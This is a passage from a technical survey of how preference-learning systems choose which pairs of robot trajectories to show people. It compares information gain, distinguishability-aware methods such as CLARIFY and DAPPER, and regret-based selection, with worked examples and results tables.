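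Choosing pairs by information gain aligned the learned weights with the true ones in fewer queries on all four tasks, with and without an "About Equal" option. Simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers, or votes for the trajectory with the lower return. The table lists the average number of wrong answers per user.

| Task | Information gain | Volume removal | Information gain, with "About Equal" | Volume removal, with "About Equal" |
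|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control system | 2.8 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Driver | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Tosser | 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Fetch | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The difference was largest in the early queries, when the learner has the least information and a wrong answer can distort its estimates most. Information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random pairs did, so most of the contrast in the table comes from volume removal choosing near-ties.

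Volume removal does worst when it can choose two identical trajectories, which a fixed pool of random pairs is unlikely to contain. The team therefore repeated the comparison on three of the tasks with a search over all possible actions, and learning was again faster with information gain. Participants in a user study also rated the questions chosen by information gain as easier.

These simulations favour information gain because the simulated users made mistakes according to the same formula that the score uses to predict them. The results show that the score works when its assumptions hold, but they don't establish that it works with people.

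### Beyond weighted sums

A weighted sum of features can't express every preference. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) taught a robot a version of mini-golf with eight targets, each worth a different number of points to the user. The features were the speed and angle of the shot. A weighted sum of these can favour hitting harder or further left, but it can't favour a target in the middle.

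They modelled the reward as a Gaussian process, which gives every trajectory an expected reward and a variance, and every two trajectories a covariance. Their version of the score needs no sampling. It depends on the expected gap between the two rewards, the noise in the person's answers and the variance of the estimated gap,

$$g = \mathrm{Var}(f_1) + \mathrm{Var}(f_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_1, f_2),$$

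where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two rewards. The covariance term cancels errors that the two estimates share, so this score, like ensemble disagreement, is zero for two copies of one trajectory and low for close look-alikes.

Ten people each answered 15 queries for each of three methods. The Gaussian process trained on pairs with high information gain predicted 74% of their answers to new random pairs. The same model trained on random pairs predicted 62%, as did a weighted sum trained on pairs with high information gain. A good selection score couldn't make up for a reward model that couldn't represent what people wanted. The percentages are rough because the test set had only five answers per person, but participants also rated the first method's final shot highest, at 6.9 out of 9, against 5.1 and 3.4 for the other two.

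Gaussian processes become slow when trajectories have many features. A neural network can handle more features, but it has thousands of weights or more, and it is hard to sample from a posterior over all of them. The simplest substitute for those samples is an ensemble. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) treats each network in an ensemble as one draw from the posterior and puts its predictions into the formula for information gain. The agent learned from fewer trials than PEBBLE did, but it also had a learned simulator to plan with, so the comparison is weak evidence that choosing pairs by information gain helped.

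Liu, Datta and their co-authors used an agent that plans by generating many action sequences, keeping the best and generating variations on them, round after round. By the last round the sequences are nearly alike, so the researchers drew candidates from every round to avoid asking people to compare trajectories that were too similar.

Scoring can find an informative pair only if the pool contains one, so *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) designs the candidates to make more informative pairs available. In tests with ten simulated users, on a grid world and on street maps, its method's queries had higher information gain than those of the other methods over the first ten rounds. The method also reached the true reward fastest, within 15 rounds.

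### PreferenceEKF

An ensemble of five networks represents the posterior with only five reward functions, and each additional one requires training another network. PreferenceEKF, which Zhou and Biyik published in September 2026, keeps a posterior from which a program can draw any number of reward functions. The method relies on the observation that a network can often learn a task while its weights move in only a few directions.

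1. **Warm up.** Train one network on eight answered queries and save its weights at regular intervals along the way.
2. **Find the main directions.** From 200 of these snapshots, compute the 200 directions in which the weights varied most. The program can now describe a network by 200 numbers, $z$, instead of more than 4,000 weights, $\theta$. The conversion is $\theta = Az + \theta_*$, where the columns of $A$ are the directions and $\theta_*$ is the last snapshot.
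3. **Set a starting belief.** Give $z$ a normal distribution with mean $\mu = 0$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. This matrix has 40,000 entries. For all the weights it would have more than 16 million.
4. **Choose a query.** Draw 100 values of $z$, convert each into a full network and use their predictions to compute information gain for pairs in a pool of 150,000. Ask about the pair with the highest score.
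5. **Update the belief.** Adjust $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ using this one answer, then return to step 4.

Step 5 uses an extended Kalman filter, a method that engineers developed for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is $z$ and the measurement is the person's answer. Let $y$ be 1 if the person chose the first clip and 0 otherwise, and let $P$ be the probability of that choice under the current mean. The filter replaces the logistic curve with a straight line around the current mean. The slope of that line is

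$$h = P(1-P)\,(\nabla_z R_1 - \nabla_z R_2),$$

which describes how the prediction would change if $z$ changed. In simplified notation, the update is

$$K = \frac{\Sigma h}{h^\top \Sigma h + v}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu + K(y - P), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - K h^\top \Sigma.$$

The constant $v$ allows for errors in the answers, and $K$ determines how far the belief moves. Zhou and Biyik use a starting variance of 0.07 and also set $v$ to 0.07. With these values and a single parameter, $K$ is 0.5 when $P$ is 50% and the slope is 1. A vote for the first clip then moves the mean by 0.25 and halves the variance. If the model had already predicted that vote with 95% confidence, the slope would be 0.19, the mean would move by less than 0.01, and the variance would barely change. Because the curve bends, the program redraws the line and repeats the calculation five times for each answer.

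The filter processes each answer only once, whereas the competing methods retrain on all the answers so far after each query. A run of 60 queries took about 12 minutes with the filter, about five times as long with an ensemble, and 13 hours with last-layer MCMC, which samples the weights of the network's final layer.

Zhou and Biyik tested the methods on 12 tasks, including mazes, simulated walking robots and a robot hand that twirls a pen. Simulated teachers answered according to the Bradley-Terry model and made mistakes on roughly 5% to 15% of queries. They scored each method by the probability its reward model gave to the correct answers on 3,000 test queries, averaged over the course of learning. The second column of the table gives each method's improvement from choosing pairs by information gain instead of at random. The third gives PreferenceEKF's lead when both methods used information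 gain.

| Method | Improvement over random pairs | PreferenceEKF's lead |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 (p = 0.077) | – |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |
| Dropout | −0.02 (p = 0.825) | 0.25 (p < 0.001) |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 (p = 0.011) | 0.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 (p < 0.001) | 0.01 (p = 0.064) |

(The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the trained weights.)

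PreferenceEKF learned faster than the ensemble, dropout and Laplace methods, but it gained almost nothing from choosing its pairs. Even with random pairs, it would have led the ensemble with chosen pairs by about 0.04. On these tasks, learning better from each answer helped more than choosing better pairs. PreferenceEKF also stayed ahead when every method used five draws, so its larger number of draws doesn't explain the lead.

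Averaged over the methods, information gain was the best score, followed by disagreement and then predictive entropy. With disagreement or predictive entropy, neither PreferenceEKF nor last-layer MCMC did better than with random pairs.

Two further results limit what we can conclude from the scores. When Zhou and Biyik replaced the simulated answers with crowdsourced human ones, none of the five methods did better with chosen pairs than with random ones. They suspect that the annotators wanted different things, which a posterior with a single peak can't represent. When they trained agents on the learned rewards, the agents performed about equally well whichever method had produced the reward model.

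### The assumed person

The learner computes expected information gain from its posterior over reward functions and a model of how a person with a given reward function would answer. If either is wrong, a pair can score high even when the person's answer would reveal little about their reward function.

Pair C shows how much information gain can depend on the rule. Its gain comes from the rare vote for the second clip, which is almost impossible under three of the reward functions. Suppose that people press a random key 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. The probability of 0.99 then falls to 0.94, and a vote for the second clip may be a slip. The information gain of C falls from 0.25 to 0.16 bits, while that of D falls only from 0.19 to 0.15. A learner that ignores such slips will overrate pairs like C and draw a strong conclusion from any slip that occurs.

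Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as accurate as its model of the person. They also show how to learn the person's noise level along with the reward, although the exact version takes much more computation.

People may also overlook part of what they see. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that they judge the whole return, with every feature counted. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, add a number $\beta_l$ for each feature $l$, which stands for how much attention the person pays to it. The probability of choosing trajectory A over trajectory B becomes

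$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\sum_l \beta_l w_l\,[\phi_l(A) - \phi_l(B)]\right)},$$

where $w_l$ is the weight of the feature in the reward and $\phi_l$ its total over the trajectory. If $\beta_l$ is zero, the person answers as if the feature didn't exist. A pair that differs only in such features then has no information gain, although the standard formula might rank it first.

The same team studied what happens when the posterior is wrong at the start. Their robot first learned from demonstrations, such as a person guiding its arm to carry a cup of coffee. Someone who concentrates on keeping the cup away from a laptop may not notice how close it comes to a bystander. The robot can then wrongly conclude that the distance to the bystander doesn't matter.

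This kind of misplaced confidence lowers the scores of the pairs that would correct it. Suppose there are two candidate reward functions, one predicting a 95% chance of a vote for the first clip and the other 5%. If the learner considers them equally likely, the pair's expected information gain is 0.71 bits. If it gives the wrong one a probability of 95%, the expected gain is only 0.17 bits, and less useful pairs may outrank this one.

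Merker and colleagues still scored pairs by information gain but changed the robot's starting belief. They discarded its existing beliefs about neglected features and set the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. In simulation, the trajectories that the robot ranked highest had 13% more reward after five queries and 11% more after ten than with the uncorrected belief.

They also tried telling people which feature the robot was unsure about. In a study with 12 participants, the corrected belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. In simulation, though, when only one feature had been neglected, performance with explanations rose over the first few queries and then declined, because the simulated users looked only at that feature and so gave the robot no information about how to weigh it against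 the others.

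## Choosing pairs that people can tell apart

When people can't see which of two clips is better, many of them pick one anyway, and the reward model is trained on the guess as if it were a real preference. Guessing loses more information than skipping the query. Suppose someone answers half of the queries correctly and guesses on the other half. A quarter of the answers are then wrong, with no way to tell which ones. If both answers to each query were equally likely beforehand, each answer provides $1 - H(0.25)$, or 0.19 bits, on average. If the person had skipped the hard half instead, the average would have been 0.5 bits per query.

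Several research groups conclude that a selection score should explicitly include how easily a person can compare the two trajectories. Otherwise, they argue, people spend time producing noisy labels. Mu and colleagues designed S-EPOA for this reason, because they argue that selecting pairs by disagreement tends to pick trajectories that look alike.

A larger visible difference helps only when clips are hard to compare because they look alike. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also struggle to choose between clips that are equally good or equally bad. Most of the methods below aim to make clips look different, but several measure how much the clips' returns differ instead.

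### What information gain leaves out

Information gain already subtracts the person's own uncertainty, and Kadokawa and colleagues acknowledge that it implicitly favours pairs that are easier to distinguish. But the subtracted term comes from the Bradley-Terry model, so it depends only on the difference in return, not on what a viewer can see.

Two clips might show a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee, with the arm moving slightly faster and the cup tilting by a few degrees in one of them. Reward functions that heavily penalise tilt and those that favour speed may confidently predict opposite answers. The clips would then be like pair B in the earlier table, with an information gain of 0.71 bits. But if viewers notice the difference only 30% of the time and otherwise guess, the predictions of 95% and 5% move to 63.5% and 36.5%, and the gain falls to 0.05 bits. Pair D, at 0.19 bits, would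 then be a better choice if everyone could see how its clips differ.

How often this happens depends on the reward function. With a weighted sum of a few features, clips that look alike usually have similar features and therefore similar returns, so they already score low on information gain. But a neural network can assign very different returns to clips that differ only in details nobody would notice. The case for a separate perception term is therefore stronger for neural networks than for the simple reward functions on which Bıyık and colleagues tested information gain.

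One remedy keeps information gain but changes the model of the person. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, assume that a user has an ideal point $w$ in a space of features and prefers whichever option is closer to it. The user's error in judging an option grows with the option's squared distance from $w$. The probability of choosing option $p$ over option $q$ is

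$$P(p \succ q) = \Phi\left(\frac{\lVert w-q\rVert^2 - \lVert w-p\rVert^2}{\sigma_0\sqrt{\lVert w-q\rVert^4 + \lVert w-p\rVert^4}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the logistic curve and $\sigma_0$ sets the size of the errors. Take a single feature, an ideal point 1 unit above the midpoint of the two options, and $\sigma_0 = 0.25$. If the options lie 0.1 units on either side of the midpoint, the user picks the closer one 75% of the time. At 1 unit this rises to 98%, and at 10 units it is back to 75%.

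The most reliable pairs are therefore a moderate distance apart. The team's method, Info-Synth, constructs a pair directly instead of scoring a pool. It centres the pair on the current estimate of $w$, places the two options along the direction in which that estimate is most uncertain, and searches for the best distance between them. The penalty for very different options is an assumption, based on the argument that people lose a common basis for comparing them. S-EPOA and SENIOR, described below, have no such penalty.

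### Segments from different skills

S-EPOA starts by teaching the agent a range of distinct behaviours, called skills, before anyone answers a query. The agent's policy receives an extra input $z$, which identifies the skill. During this phase the agent earns the reward

$$r = \log q(s \mid z) - \log p(s),$$

where $q(s \mid z)$ is the estimated probability of visiting state $s$ under skill $z$, and $p(s)$ is the probability of visiting it under any skill. The reward is high for states that are typical of one skill and rare otherwise, so different values of $z$ come to produce different behaviour.

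The program then selects queries as follows:

1. Train a network, $R_\theta(z)$, to predict the return that trajectories from skill $z$ would have under the current reward model.
2. Sample candidate pairs of segments and record the skills, $z_0$ and $z_1$, that produced them.
3. Compute the difference between the two skills' predicted returns, and the variance of the reward models' predicted preferences.
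4. Rescale both quantities to lie between 0 and 1, and combine them into the score
$$I = \left(1 + |R_\theta(z_0) - R_\theta(z_1)|\right)\left(1 + \mathrm{Var}(P)\right).$$
5. Ask about the pairs with the highest scores.

A pair with the maximum disagreement between the reward models and no difference between the skills scores 2. A pair with the maximum difference and no disagreement also scores 2, even though the reward models already agree on the answer. A pair halfway up both scales scores higher, at 2.25.

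The distinguishability term measures how differently the reward model values two skills, not how different they look. Hopping and crawling look nothing alike, but their measured difference is zero if the reward model values them equally. S-EPOA relies on the earlier training phase to make segments look different. The reward model's values are least reliable in the first sessions, when people have answered few queries.

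Mu and colleagues tested S-EPOA on simulated walking robots and robot arms, where it outperformed the other methods in most cases. The table shows the agent's return, with standard deviations, for S-EPOA and for SURF, a method that selects queries by disagreement. In both methods, the reward model also labels extra pairs itself when it is confident. The simulated teacher chose at random when the returns of the two full trajectories differed by less than 30% of the recent average return.

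| Queries | S-EPOA | SURF |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 444 ± 39 | 404 ± 116 |
| 1,000 | 464 ± 37 | 438 ± 96 |
| 2,000 | 507 ± 19 | 488 ± 22 |
| 10,000 | 569 ± 197 | 468 ± 23 |

S-EPOA's lead shrinks from 10% at 500 queries to 4% at 2,000. It is larger at 10,000, but S-EPOA's results there vary so much between runs that the average means little.

When the team tested the components separately on a running four-legged robot, learning skills first improved the results with either selection rule, and replacing disagreement with the new score improved them further. S-EPOA also learned faster even with a teacher that never made mistakes. More accurate answers can't explain that advantage, so at least part of the benefit probably comes from more varied behaviour in the candidate pool.

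The test with the error-prone teacher suits S-EPOA particularly well, because that teacher guesses when returns are close and S-EPOA favours pairs whose predicted returns are far apart. A person who overlooks small visual details would make different mistakes.

### Learning from "cannot tell" answers

When people skip a query, they show that the pair is hard to compare. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses skipped queries to learn which segments people can tell apart. It selects queries from a fixed set of recordings. An encoder network turns each segment into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the distance $\ell$ between two embeddings is meant to reflect how easily a person can compare the segments.

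Two loss functions shape the embeddings. The ambiguity loss is

$$L_{\text{amb}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{clear}}\left[\ell(z_0, z_1)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{cannot tell}}\left[\ell(z_0, z_1)\right],$$

where $z_0$ and $z_1$ are now the two segments' embeddings. Minimising it pushes segments apart if a person could choose between them and pulls them together if not. Used alone, it tends to overfit when there are few answers, and it can collapse ambiguous segments to a single point.

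The quadrilateral loss counteracts this by also using which segment the person preferred. Take two answered queries. Let $a$ and $a'$ be the embeddings of the two preferred segments, and $b$ and $b'$ those of the two rejected ones. The loss is

$$L_{\text{quad}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(a, a') + \ell(b, b')\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(a, b') + \ell(a', b)\right].$$

Minimising the loss moves preferred segments towards each other and away from rejected ones. Because the loss works on pairs of queries, 100 answers provide 4,950 training examples.

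Mu and colleagues also state a theorem according to which the best encoder under the ambiguity loss places every clear pair farther apart than every ambiguous pair, by a fixed margin. This can't hold in general. Suppose a teacher skips any pair whose returns differ by less than 10. Two pairs with gaps of 9.99 and 10.01 can be almost identical, and a continuous encoder has to give them almost the same distance, yet one is ambiguous and the other is clear. The selection rule doesn't need the margin, though. It only needs clear answers to be more common at some distances than at others:

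1. Train the encoder and the reward models on answers to a random batch of queries.
2. Group the answered queries by embedding distance $d$ and compute the share $c(d)$ of clear answers in each group.
3. Give each group a weight, the average of two quantities: $\max(0, 2c-1)$ and $c/(1-c)$, each divided by its total over all groups.
4. Keep each candidate pair with a probability proportional to the weight for its distance, and reject the rest.
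5. From the pairs that remain, ask about those with the highest disagreement.
6. Update the encoder and the reward models, then select the next batch.

If 30%, 60% and 90% of the answers in three groups are clear, the groups' weights are 0.02, 0.17 and 0.81, so a pair from the clearest group is about five times as likely to be kept as one from the middle group. Random rejection keeps some of the less clear pairs, and the method did worse when the team took only the clearest ones.

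The benchmark covers seven robot-arm tasks, scored by success rate in per cent, and two locomotion tasks, scored by return. The simulated teacher skipped a query if the two segments' returns differed by less than 50% or 70% of an average segment's return. The disagreement columns show results for the method of Shin and colleagues.

| Task | Disagreement, 50% | CLARIFY, 50% | Disagreement, 70% | CLARIFY, 70% | True reward |
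|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a box | 8.3 | 29.4 | 7.4 | 17.5 | 94.9 |
| Turn a dial | 57.3 | 77.5 | 63.4 | 79.4 | 76.5 |
| Open a drawer | 72.7 | 83.5 | 46.5 | 78.6 | 98.6 |
| Pull a handle | 83.9 | 95.0 | 84.0 | 95.0 | 99.3 |
| Hammer | 14.8 | 26.8 | 5.0 | 28.8 | 72.0 |
| Insert a peg | 22.0 | 24.3 | 23.8 | 23.0 | 88.4 |
| Sweep into a hole | 61.0 | 68.0 | 52.0 | 59.7 | 79.4 |
| Cheetah, running | 532 | 617 | 514 | 593 | 607 |
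| Walker, walking | 646 | 796 | 664 | 817 | 830 |

On the arm tasks, CLARIFY's average success rate was 58% at the lower threshold and 55% at the higher one, compared with 46% and 40% when pairs were chosen by disagreement alone. It had the best average of the six preference-learning methods on every task except peg insertion at the higher threshold. Several individual results are noisy; the box-closing rate of 29.4%, for instance, has a standard deviation of 16 points over six runs. On the hardest tasks, better queries closed only a small part of the gap to an agent trained on the true reward.

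The team also removed each loss in turn. On the sweeping task, the success rate was 40% with neither loss, 53% with the ambiguity loss alone, 62% with the quadrilateral loss alone and 68% with both. More of the gain came from ordinary preferences than from the "cannot tell" answers that motivated the method. Choosing pairs by disagreement without any filter reached 61%, so using a poor embedding to filter pairs seems worse than not filtering them.

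Kadokawa and colleagues use "can't decide" answers to shape behaviour as well as to select queries. After every ten queries, DAPPER trains a new policy from scratch, because a policy that develops gradually keeps producing similar trajectories. Each query compares the new policy with an earlier one. A second network, the discriminator, learns from past answers to predict whether a person could choose between two trajectories, and the program is more likely to draw an earlier policy if the discriminator predicts a clear choice. The new policy is trained on the reward

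$$r = (1-\beta)R^H + \beta R^D,$$

where $R^H$ is the reward learned from preferences and $R^D$ is the average predicted ease of telling the new policy from the earlier ones. The team set $\beta$ to 0.6, so being distinguishable had more weight than being preferred.

DAPPER was tested on a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn a target body height and tilt. In the hardest setting, where the simulated teacher could answer only if one trajectory was much closer to the target, DAPPER needed the fewest queries. One DAPPER variant needed more than three times as many, and the methods that drew both trajectories from a single policy failed to reach the target within 2,000 queries. Most of this advantage may come from a better candidate pool. DAPPER requires a full training run for every ten answers, which is practical in a fast simulator but not on a physical robot.

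### Large movements in different directions

Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, measure visible differences directly from the motion of a robot arm. Their score needs no answers from people and no reward model:

1. Sample random pairs of segments.
2. At each step of a segment, estimate how densely the gripper's positions cluster around its current position:
$$\hat f(p_t) = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\left(\frac{p_t - p_i}{h}\right).$$
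Here $n$ is the number of steps, $K$ is a bell curve and $h$ is its width.
3. Add up these densities over both segments and take the inverse as the pair's motion score. Keep the pairs with the highest scores.
4. For each remaining segment, find the direction in which its states vary most. Ask about the pairs with the lowest dot product between the two directions.

The motion score strongly penalises stillness. In a segment of 50 steps, the densities for a motionless gripper can add up to 50 times the total for one that keeps moving to new places. A pair with one still segment and one moving segment can therefore score about 25 times lower than a pair with two moving ones. The penalty removes clips in which nothing happens, but also some very easy comparisons, such as between an arm reaching for a door handle and an arm doing nothing.

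As published, the direction score can give two identical movements the best possible score. $v$ and $-v$ describe the direction of greatest variation equally well, so the dot product for identical movements is 1 or −1 depending on an arbitrary choice of sign, and −1 scores best. Taking the absolute value of the dot product would prevent this.

On six simulated tasks with doors, windows and handles, adding SENIOR to PEBBLE raised the average final success rate from 53% to 86%. Adding it to MRN, which also adjusts the reward model based on how well the agent learns from it, raised the rate from 54% to 97%. These gains also include the effect of SENIOR's exploration bonus, which gives the agent extra reward for reaching rarely visited states that resemble those in people's answers.

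The simulated teacher in this experiment always chose the segment with the higher true reward, even on difficult pairs. The improvement therefore can't come from cleaner labels, which were the main reason for selecting easy pairs. Clips with a lot of motion may instead contain more of the behaviour that matters for the task.

### Differences and visible progress

Easy comparisons can still frustrate people if the robot never seems to improve. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, argue that choosing pairs by information gain has this effect late in learning. This method favours trajectories with equal estimated rewards but very different features.

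Suppose someone wants a robot to hand over objects gently and doesn't care how high it holds them. Each feature runs from −1 to 1, and the correct weights are 1 for gentleness and 0 for height. Once the robot has learned these weights, information gain favours pairs such as $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, a high handover and a low one that both have a reward of 0. A gentle handover at $(1, 0)$ would have a reward of 1. So even with an accurate model, the robot keeps showing the person mediocre handovers that differ only in height.

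CMA-ES, a general-purpose search method, has the opposite problem. It draws candidates from a normal distribution and moves the distribution towards those that people rank highly. The candidates improve over time, but many lie close to the centre and look alike. The team's method, CMA-ES-IG, spreads them out:

1. Draw many points from the current distribution over trajectory features.
2. Divide them into as many clusters as there are trajectories to show.
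3. Show the person the trajectory at the centre of each cluster and ask for a ranking.
4. Use the ranking to update the posterior over reward weights and to move and reshape the distribution.

Despite its name, CMA-ES-IG uses clustering to keep candidates apart instead of calculating the information gain of each set. As in Info-Synth, the distance between candidates is their distance in the feature space, which users never see. If the features leave out something people notice, or include something they don't, distant candidates may still be hard to compare.

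Dennler and colleagues report that CMA-ES-IG found behaviours closer to users' preferences than competing methods did, and that it worked better with many features and with inconsistent rankings. They tested it in simulation and on two physical robots, one that handed over objects and one that expressed emotional states through gestures.

### Allowing "about equal"

A designer can also let people report that a pair is hard, as Bıyık and colleagues do with their "About Equal" answer. Its probability is

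$$P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta} - 1)\,P(\text{first})\,P(\text{second}),$$

where $\delta$ is again the smallest perceivable difference. If $\delta$ is 1 and the first trajectory's return is 3 higher, the person chooses the first with a probability of 88%, the second with 2% and "About Equal" with 10%. For equal returns, raising $\delta$ from 1 to 2 increases the probability of "About Equal" from 46% to 76%.

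The name of $\delta$ is slightly misleading because $\delta$ is a difference in return. Someone who clearly sees two different gaits and likes them equally also answers "About Equal". CLARIFY and DAPPER train their reward models only on clear preferences, not on such ties, even though their simulated teachers decline to choose exactly when the two options are almost equally good.

People vary in how large a difference they need to tell two trajectories apart, so the team also simulated users with values of $\delta$ between 0 and 2 that the program didn't know. Learning was still faster than when users had to choose one of the two trajectories. It would have been faster still if the program had known each user's $\delta$.

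Bıyık's thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), compares the "About Equal" format with a scale on which people indicate how strongly they prefer one trajectory. Participants found the "About Equal" format slightly easier, and the rewards of the final trajectories didn't differ significantly.

### Asking which pair is easier

In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use a distinguishability query, which they first presented at a workshop in 2024. The query shows a person two pairs of trajectories. The person indicates which pair is easier to compare, then states a preference within that pair only.

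Which pair a person picks as easier to judge also gives information about how strong their preferences are. Suppose someone consistently prefers running to walking and walking to standing still. These answers rank the three behaviors but don't show whether walking is nearly as good as running or barely better than standing. If the person finds it easier to choose between walking and standing than between running and walking, the gap between walking and standing is probably larger.

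Such gaps matter when outcomes are uncertain. If standing has a value of 0 and running a value of 1, the larger gap between standing and walking puts walking above 0.5. An agent should then choose a reliable walk over an attempt to run that fails half the time and leaves it standing. Knowing only that running is better than walking, and walking better than standing, isn't enough to make that choice.

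Feng and colleagues report faster learning with fewer answers, particularly on classic control tasks, where the strength of preferences matters most. *Comparing Comparisons* also covers tasks in which robots learn to move or handle objects. But each query requires the person to watch up to four clips instead of two, so a fair comparison with ordinary queries must count viewing time as well as answers.

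Inferring a stronger preference from an easier comparison also assumes that people judge ease by how much better one trajectory is. Someone might instead pick the pair whose clips look more different. A hopping robot and a crawling one are easy to tell apart, but if the person likes both equally, the program would wrongly infer a strong preference.

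## Choosing pairs that bear on what the agent will do

An agent can behave identically under many reward functions. An answer that only helps to tell those functions apart gives information about the reward but doesn't change how the agent acts. Some researchers therefore score a pair by how much the answer could improve the agent's behaviour.

Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes, and two reward functions are equally likely. One subtracts 0.2 points per minute and nothing per road crossing. The other subtracts 1 point per minute and 3 points per crossing.

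| Route | Minutes | Crossings | Return if only time counts | Return if crossings count too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | −0.8 | −4 |
| B | 5 | 1 | −1.0 | −8 |
| C | 6 | 2 | −1.2 | −12 |

Both reward functions rank the routes in the same order, so the robot takes route A either way. Yet comparing A with B has an information gain of 0.22 bits, slightly more than pair D in the earlier table. The chance of a vote for A is 55% if only time counts and 98% under the other function, so a vote for B would be strong evidence that only time counts. The answer shows how strongly the person prefers A, which doesn't affect the choice of route.

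Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, found a similar pattern in Driver, the simulated car task. They drew 3,000 random sets of reward weights and planned the best path for each. The distances between these weights and a user's true weights were spread evenly, but the paths fell into a few groups of almost equal quality.

The same issue comes up when a learner requests demonstrations. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a learner trying to learn as much as possible about the reward may request demonstrations from states it has already learned to avoid. These demonstrations are still useful if the reward function is itself the object of study, as in research on animal behaviour.

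### Telling apart the policies that may be best

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates its method, IDRL, with a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot has only four moves, and two routes might be best. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, but one also collects the apple and the other the corn. The robot would need four ratings, one for each food, to learn the whole reward function, but it needs only the ratings for the apple and the corn to choose a route.

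IDRL selects a query in three steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and train a policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
2. Find the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain:
$$\pi_1, \pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi, \pi'} H\left[G(\pi) - G(\pi')\right].$$
3. Ask the query $q$ whose answer $y$ should reveal the most about that difference:
$$q^* = \arg\max_q I\left(G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2);\, y\right).$$

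Here $G(\pi)$ is the learner's belief about the expected return of policy $\pi$, $H$ is entropy and $I$ is information gain. Because the score depends on the difference between the returns, anything that both policies collect cancels out. If the reward model is a Gaussian process, both steps reduce to comparing variances. Suppose the values of the foods are independent and each has variance 1. The difference between the two routes' returns then has variance 2. An exact rating of the cherry leaves it at 2, and an exact rating of the apple cuts it to 1.

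A more obvious score would be the information gained about which policy is best. Lindner and colleagues rejected it because the learner would have to track a distribution over all possible policies. The learner would also use queries to distinguish policies with nearly equal returns.

They got their clearest result in two simulated corridors, where a robot had to move forward and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated single clips instead of comparing pairs. The table gives the regret after 20 ratings, which is how far the trained policy's return fell below the return of a policy trained on the true reward.

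| How the clips were chosen | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing queries by information gain did no better than choosing them at random because it spread them over the whole corridor. IDRL began with clips near the starting point and moved on as the policy improved. It produced much better policies, even though its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall.

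The evidence is weaker for comparisons. With pairs of trajectories in Driver, IDRL was only slightly ahead of information gain. On eight standard control tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons each, it learned faster on average but did worse than random choice on a few, including one with a running cheetah. Its candidate pool also differed by including clips of the candidate policies. Removing those clips usually hurt performance, so some of the average gain comes from the pool.

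### Looking for the costliest mistake

Wilde and colleagues measure how bad it would be to settle on the wrong reward function. They describe a task by its cost, which the robot should keep low. Let $P$ be the best path under the weights $w^P$, and $Q$ the best path under $w^Q$. If the robot takes $P$ when the person's true weights are $w^Q$, its regret is

$$r(w^P, w^Q) = \frac{c(P, w^Q)}{c(Q, w^Q)},$$

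where $c(P, w^Q)$ is the cost of path $P$ under the weights $w^Q$. A regret of 1.2 means that the path costs 20% more than necessary. The selection score counts the mistake in both directions and multiplies it by the posterior probabilities of the two sets of weights:

$$\mathcal{R} = p(w^P)\,p(w^Q)\left[r(w^P, w^Q) + r(w^Q, w^P)\right].$$

The person then compares $P$ with $Q$. A pair gets a high score if either path could well be the best one and mistaking one for the other would lead to a much worse result.

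Suppose roadworks add two minutes to the delivery robot's route A. If only time counts, B is now the best route at a cost of 1.0, and A costs 1.2. If crossings count too, A is still best at a cost of 6, and B costs 8. The regrets are 1.2 and 1.33, which gives a score of 0.63. The score has risen, but information gain has fallen from 0.22 bits, when the answer couldn't affect the route, to 0.16 bits now that it can.

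The ratio never falls below 1, so two sets of weights with the same best path still score 0.5 if each has a probability of one half. For tasks with rewards instead of costs, Wilde and colleagues used one minus the ratio, which gives such a pair a score of zero.

They compared their score with information gain on three tasks, with ten queries per run and 200 runs. Simulated users answered according to the Bradley-Terry model.

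- **Driver.** Information gain came closer to the user's true weights, but the resulting driving was equally good under both scores.
- **Driver with more features.** After ten queries chosen by information gain, the median error in the path's value was about 5%. With regret, it was close to zero after eight.
- **A mobile robot in a building with 18 marked areas.** Regret led to the best path in nearly every run after five queries. With information gain, the average error was still about 15% after eight, although the median had reached zero.

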